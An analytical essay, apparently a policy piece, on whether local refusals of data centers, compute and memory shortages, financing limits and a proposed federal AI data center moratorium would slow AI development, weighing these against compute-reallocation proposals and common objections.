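software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labor by people and AI stays the same, 10% less research compute slows progress by about 5%, and 50% less slows it by about 27%. The real effect could be larger, because AI labor also requires chips and a shortage would reduce it too. The exponents behind these estimates are uncertain.

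A shortage of compute could also make some algorithmic improvements harder to find. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In its hypothetical example, a method multiplies the efficiency of a small run by 1.1 and that of a run 100,000 times larger by 4. A company without enough compute for large tests might discard such a method.

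MacCarthy and Klaus expect companies that are short of compute to use less of it for training, because customers provide the revenue. They think scarcity would also weaken the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, since each would have less reason to fear that the other was about to train a much better model. That is possible, but scarcity also gives each company a reason to secure compute before its rival does. The outages at Anthropic suggest that customers may run short of compute before researchers do.

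### Memory, equipment and money

Refusing sites would have its full effect on AI only if sites were the industry's scarcest input. A company that cannot get memory chips, for example, cannot fill a data center even if the county approves it quickly. In May 2026, Moody's considered a semiconductor shortage the more acute limit in the near term, Fortune reported. It had forecast that memory prices would rise more than 50% in the first quarter, with data centers set to use nearly half of the world's supply. The shortage has continued. In December, Android Authority reported that the market researcher IDC estimated that AI orders and supply agreements take about half of available memory capacity.

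Electricity is also short. Morgan Stanley projects that American data centers will need 38 GW more power between 2026 and 2028 than the grid can supply. That is the shortfall before remedies such as gas turbines, fuel cells and old Bitcoin mines that already have a power connection. (Bernstein's 38 GW of stranded capacity is a separate estimate.) The backlog of transformer orders will keep new grid connections slow, and local opposition to substations, pipelines and on-site turbines can make the shortage worse.

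There is more disagreement about money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic paid for an expansion it announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion in debt for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips and lent about $15.2 billion for five data centers. Broadcom, which supplies the chips together with Google, agreed to cover part of the investors' losses on most of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Google gave similar support for the data centers.

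Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, but The Information says capital has become the main bottleneck and cites an estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt. Its article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips and rely heavily on outside money. Both views could be right for different companies. Anthropic had two much larger companies to support its debt, and a smaller company without such backers would find borrowing harder.

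Local opposition can also make data centers more expensive to finance. Lenders expect to be repaid from rent, which a tenant usually starts paying only when the building is ready. According to Fortune, the three largest hyperscalers have signed $379 billion of leases that have not yet begun, on the assumption that particular sites will open on schedule. If delays become common, lenders are likely to demand higher interest or more guarantees, even for sites that no one opposes.

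### Did the backlash cause the November market fall?

*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, August 2026) described a chain of events that AI executives feared. Voters would turn against data centers, Democrats would restrict them and Republicans would stop defending them. Construction would slow, companies would run short of compute, and investors would begin to doubt the industry's spending.

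Technology shares fell sharply in early November, and the market lost about $3 trillion. On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, President Trump blamed the fall on the Democrats' victories. Some commentators similarly argued that investors feared new AI regulation. If they were right, opposition had lowered share prices before a shortage of sites had reduced anyone's compute.

MacCarthy and Klaus reject that explanation. They point out that AI shares were already falling in October and attribute the decline to doubts about whether AI would earn enough to justify the investment. On October 14, the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but generate only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. CoreWeave's shares fell 17% soon afterward.

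The October losses show that investors had other worries but do not rule out an effect from the election. For months, polls had made restrictions on data centers look likely, so investors could have reacted to that risk before the vote. The election could also have worsened existing doubts about revenue. The timing of the fall alone cannot separate these causes.

Investors kept funding the industry. Anthropic raised about $81 billion on November 19 in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported. But the hyperscalers increasingly depend on outside money. In June, Epoch projected that investment by five of them would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. A longer fall in the market could therefore reduce new compute more than local refusals have.

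The analyst Paul Kedrosky, whom MacCarthy and Klaus quote, suggests that the backlash might save AI companies "from themselves" by stopping them from building too much. If the industry can support only some of the planned data centers, opponents may prevent bad investments without reducing useful compute. But opponents do not choose which projects to fight by their expected profits, so they could just as easily stop a data center that customers need.

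### A federal moratorium as a brake on AI

Most residents who fight a data center want to protect their utility bills, water or quiet. Some politicians also want to use limits on data centers to slow AI itself. The clearest example is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on March 25, 2026. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by his Senate office, states that the bill aims to slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up." Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors.

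The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide. It covers sites of any size used to develop or run AI models "at scale," as well as sites above 20 MW that have liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kW to a rack. Local moratoriums usually spare projects that already have permits, but this bill would halt construction already under way. Existing data centers could keep running, but the bill does not define "upgrading," so it is unclear whether their owners could replace old chips with faster ones.

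The freeze has no end date. Congress would first have to pass laws that:

- require federal approval of AI products before release
- prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public
- ensure that new data centers do not raise utility bills or harm the environment
- let affected communities approve or reject data centers
- end government subsidies for them and require union jobs

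One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly.

The bill's findings refer directly to catastrophic risk, citing AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out" and a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The bill's supporters often emphasize other concerns. Sanders's office said unsafe AI products could threaten "the future of humanity", among other things. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's House office, instead refers to "long-term economic and social stability" in the matching passage.

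In March, Fortune (2026) considered the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. Its prospects have improved since Democrats won both chambers in November. At a press conference on November 17, several current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass it, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Republican senator Josh Hawley has also called for a moratorium. But President Trump supports building data centers and could veto the bill. Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override him. In August, Morgan Stanley did not expect a nationwide moratorium, because it would weaken the United States in its competition with China.

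The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, supports a national moratorium for a different reason. Its *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* mainly argues that towns face a collective action problem. When one town approves a data center, electricity bills can rise across the region, but if it refuses, the developer can go to a neighboring town with weaker rules. The institute's example is xAI's expansion from Memphis into Southaven, Mississippi, although Southaven also offered the company a former power plant site.

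A national freeze would keep developers from simply moving a project to a neighboring town. AI Now wants a temporary freeze to give states and towns time to write their own rules, and wants any federal rules to let them adopt stricter ones. This argument does not depend on AI being dangerous, so a reader who expects AI to be safe could still accept it. Someone worried mainly about AI risk might find a temporary pause too weak.

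### Would AI safety writers choose this brake?

Writers who want to slow AI for safety reasons often prefer limits on how companies use their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. The companies would then move compute from research on more capable models to safety research and serving customers.

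In one illustrative example, a company cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 64% to 19%, a 70% reduction, without closing any data centers. By the formula that Tadepalli uses, this would slow software progress by about 42% if labor stayed the same, while a shortage of sites that cut research compute by 10% would slow it by only 5%.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid acceleration as AI takes over AI research) by about a year. They think this is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on stronger rules. Tadepalli similarly argues that the importance of research compute is a reason to favor regulations that restrict it.

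A limit on new sites would be much less precise, because it would leave existing chips in place and let each company decide what to cut. A company could keep its research going by giving customers less computing power, which would make AI products scarcer without making the next model safer.

backslashN argues that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters may not work if companies can train frontier models with as little compute as Kaplan's figures imply. A construction freeze has the same weakness, because existing data centers have enough chips for many such training runs. A freeze could still reduce how many experiments a company runs and how many copies of a model it can use at once.

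### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that the work would move abroad. Local refusals don't prevent this, although opposition is growing in many other countries too. The federal bill would address it by banning exports of AI chips and servers to countries without comparable laws. Few countries have such laws, so the ban would initially cover most of the world.

Enforcing the ban would be difficult. Epoch has found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. China also makes its own chips, though its data centers are still far behind. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. If the Huawei site's capacity multiplied by 2.5 each year while Colossus 2's stayed the same, it would catch up in about three years. A short American pause might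 therefore reduce the country's lead only slightly, but an open-ended freeze could eliminate it.

Another objection is that communities refuse sites because of local harms, not AI risk. A town might welcome a quiet data center with its own power supply even if a company used it to train a dangerous model, and reject a noisy one that hosted hospital records. Developers can also remove much of the opposition by using less water or paying for their own electricity, which would end the slowdown without reducing the AI risk.

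Even statewide proposals can have this problem. Senator Raphael Warnock supports a moratorium in Georgia, his home state, that would exempt projects that do not raise bills, pollute or rely on secret deals, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). None of those conditions concerns what the AI can do. By contrast, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies agree on limits for their models and not exceed them until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. Kaplan supports developing shared measures for that purpose.

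The federal bill partly addresses this objection by making safety review of AI products a condition for ending the freeze. Supporters can also point out that voters already have some power over data centers, while a company can abandon a voluntary limit on its models. But local refusals are a slow way to respond to danger. A site refused in 2026 might not have opened until 2028, and the refusal does not affect the models companies are training now.

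Smaller companies could also suffer first. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If new sites became scarce, companies that already owned chips could keep using them, while those that rented would face higher prices.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute, but they can outbid most other customers. Top AI companies still use a minority of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI explains, so for a few years they can increase their compute faster than the world total grows by taking a larger share. A modest shortage might therefore hurt universities and startups long before it slowed development of the most advanced models. Smaller data centers are easier to get approved, and building them would help some of these users. Under the federal bill, however, they wouldn't help users who needed the sites for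 AI at scale.

Matt Hasan, an economist and AI strategist, told Newsweek that a national moratorium would be "blunt and economically costly". He would instead make developers pay the extra costs they create. That would address residents' complaints about bills, but it would not slow AI much if developers could afford to pay. Sanders wants the moratorium because he considers the speed of AI development a danger in itself, so cheaper electricity for households would not satisfy him.
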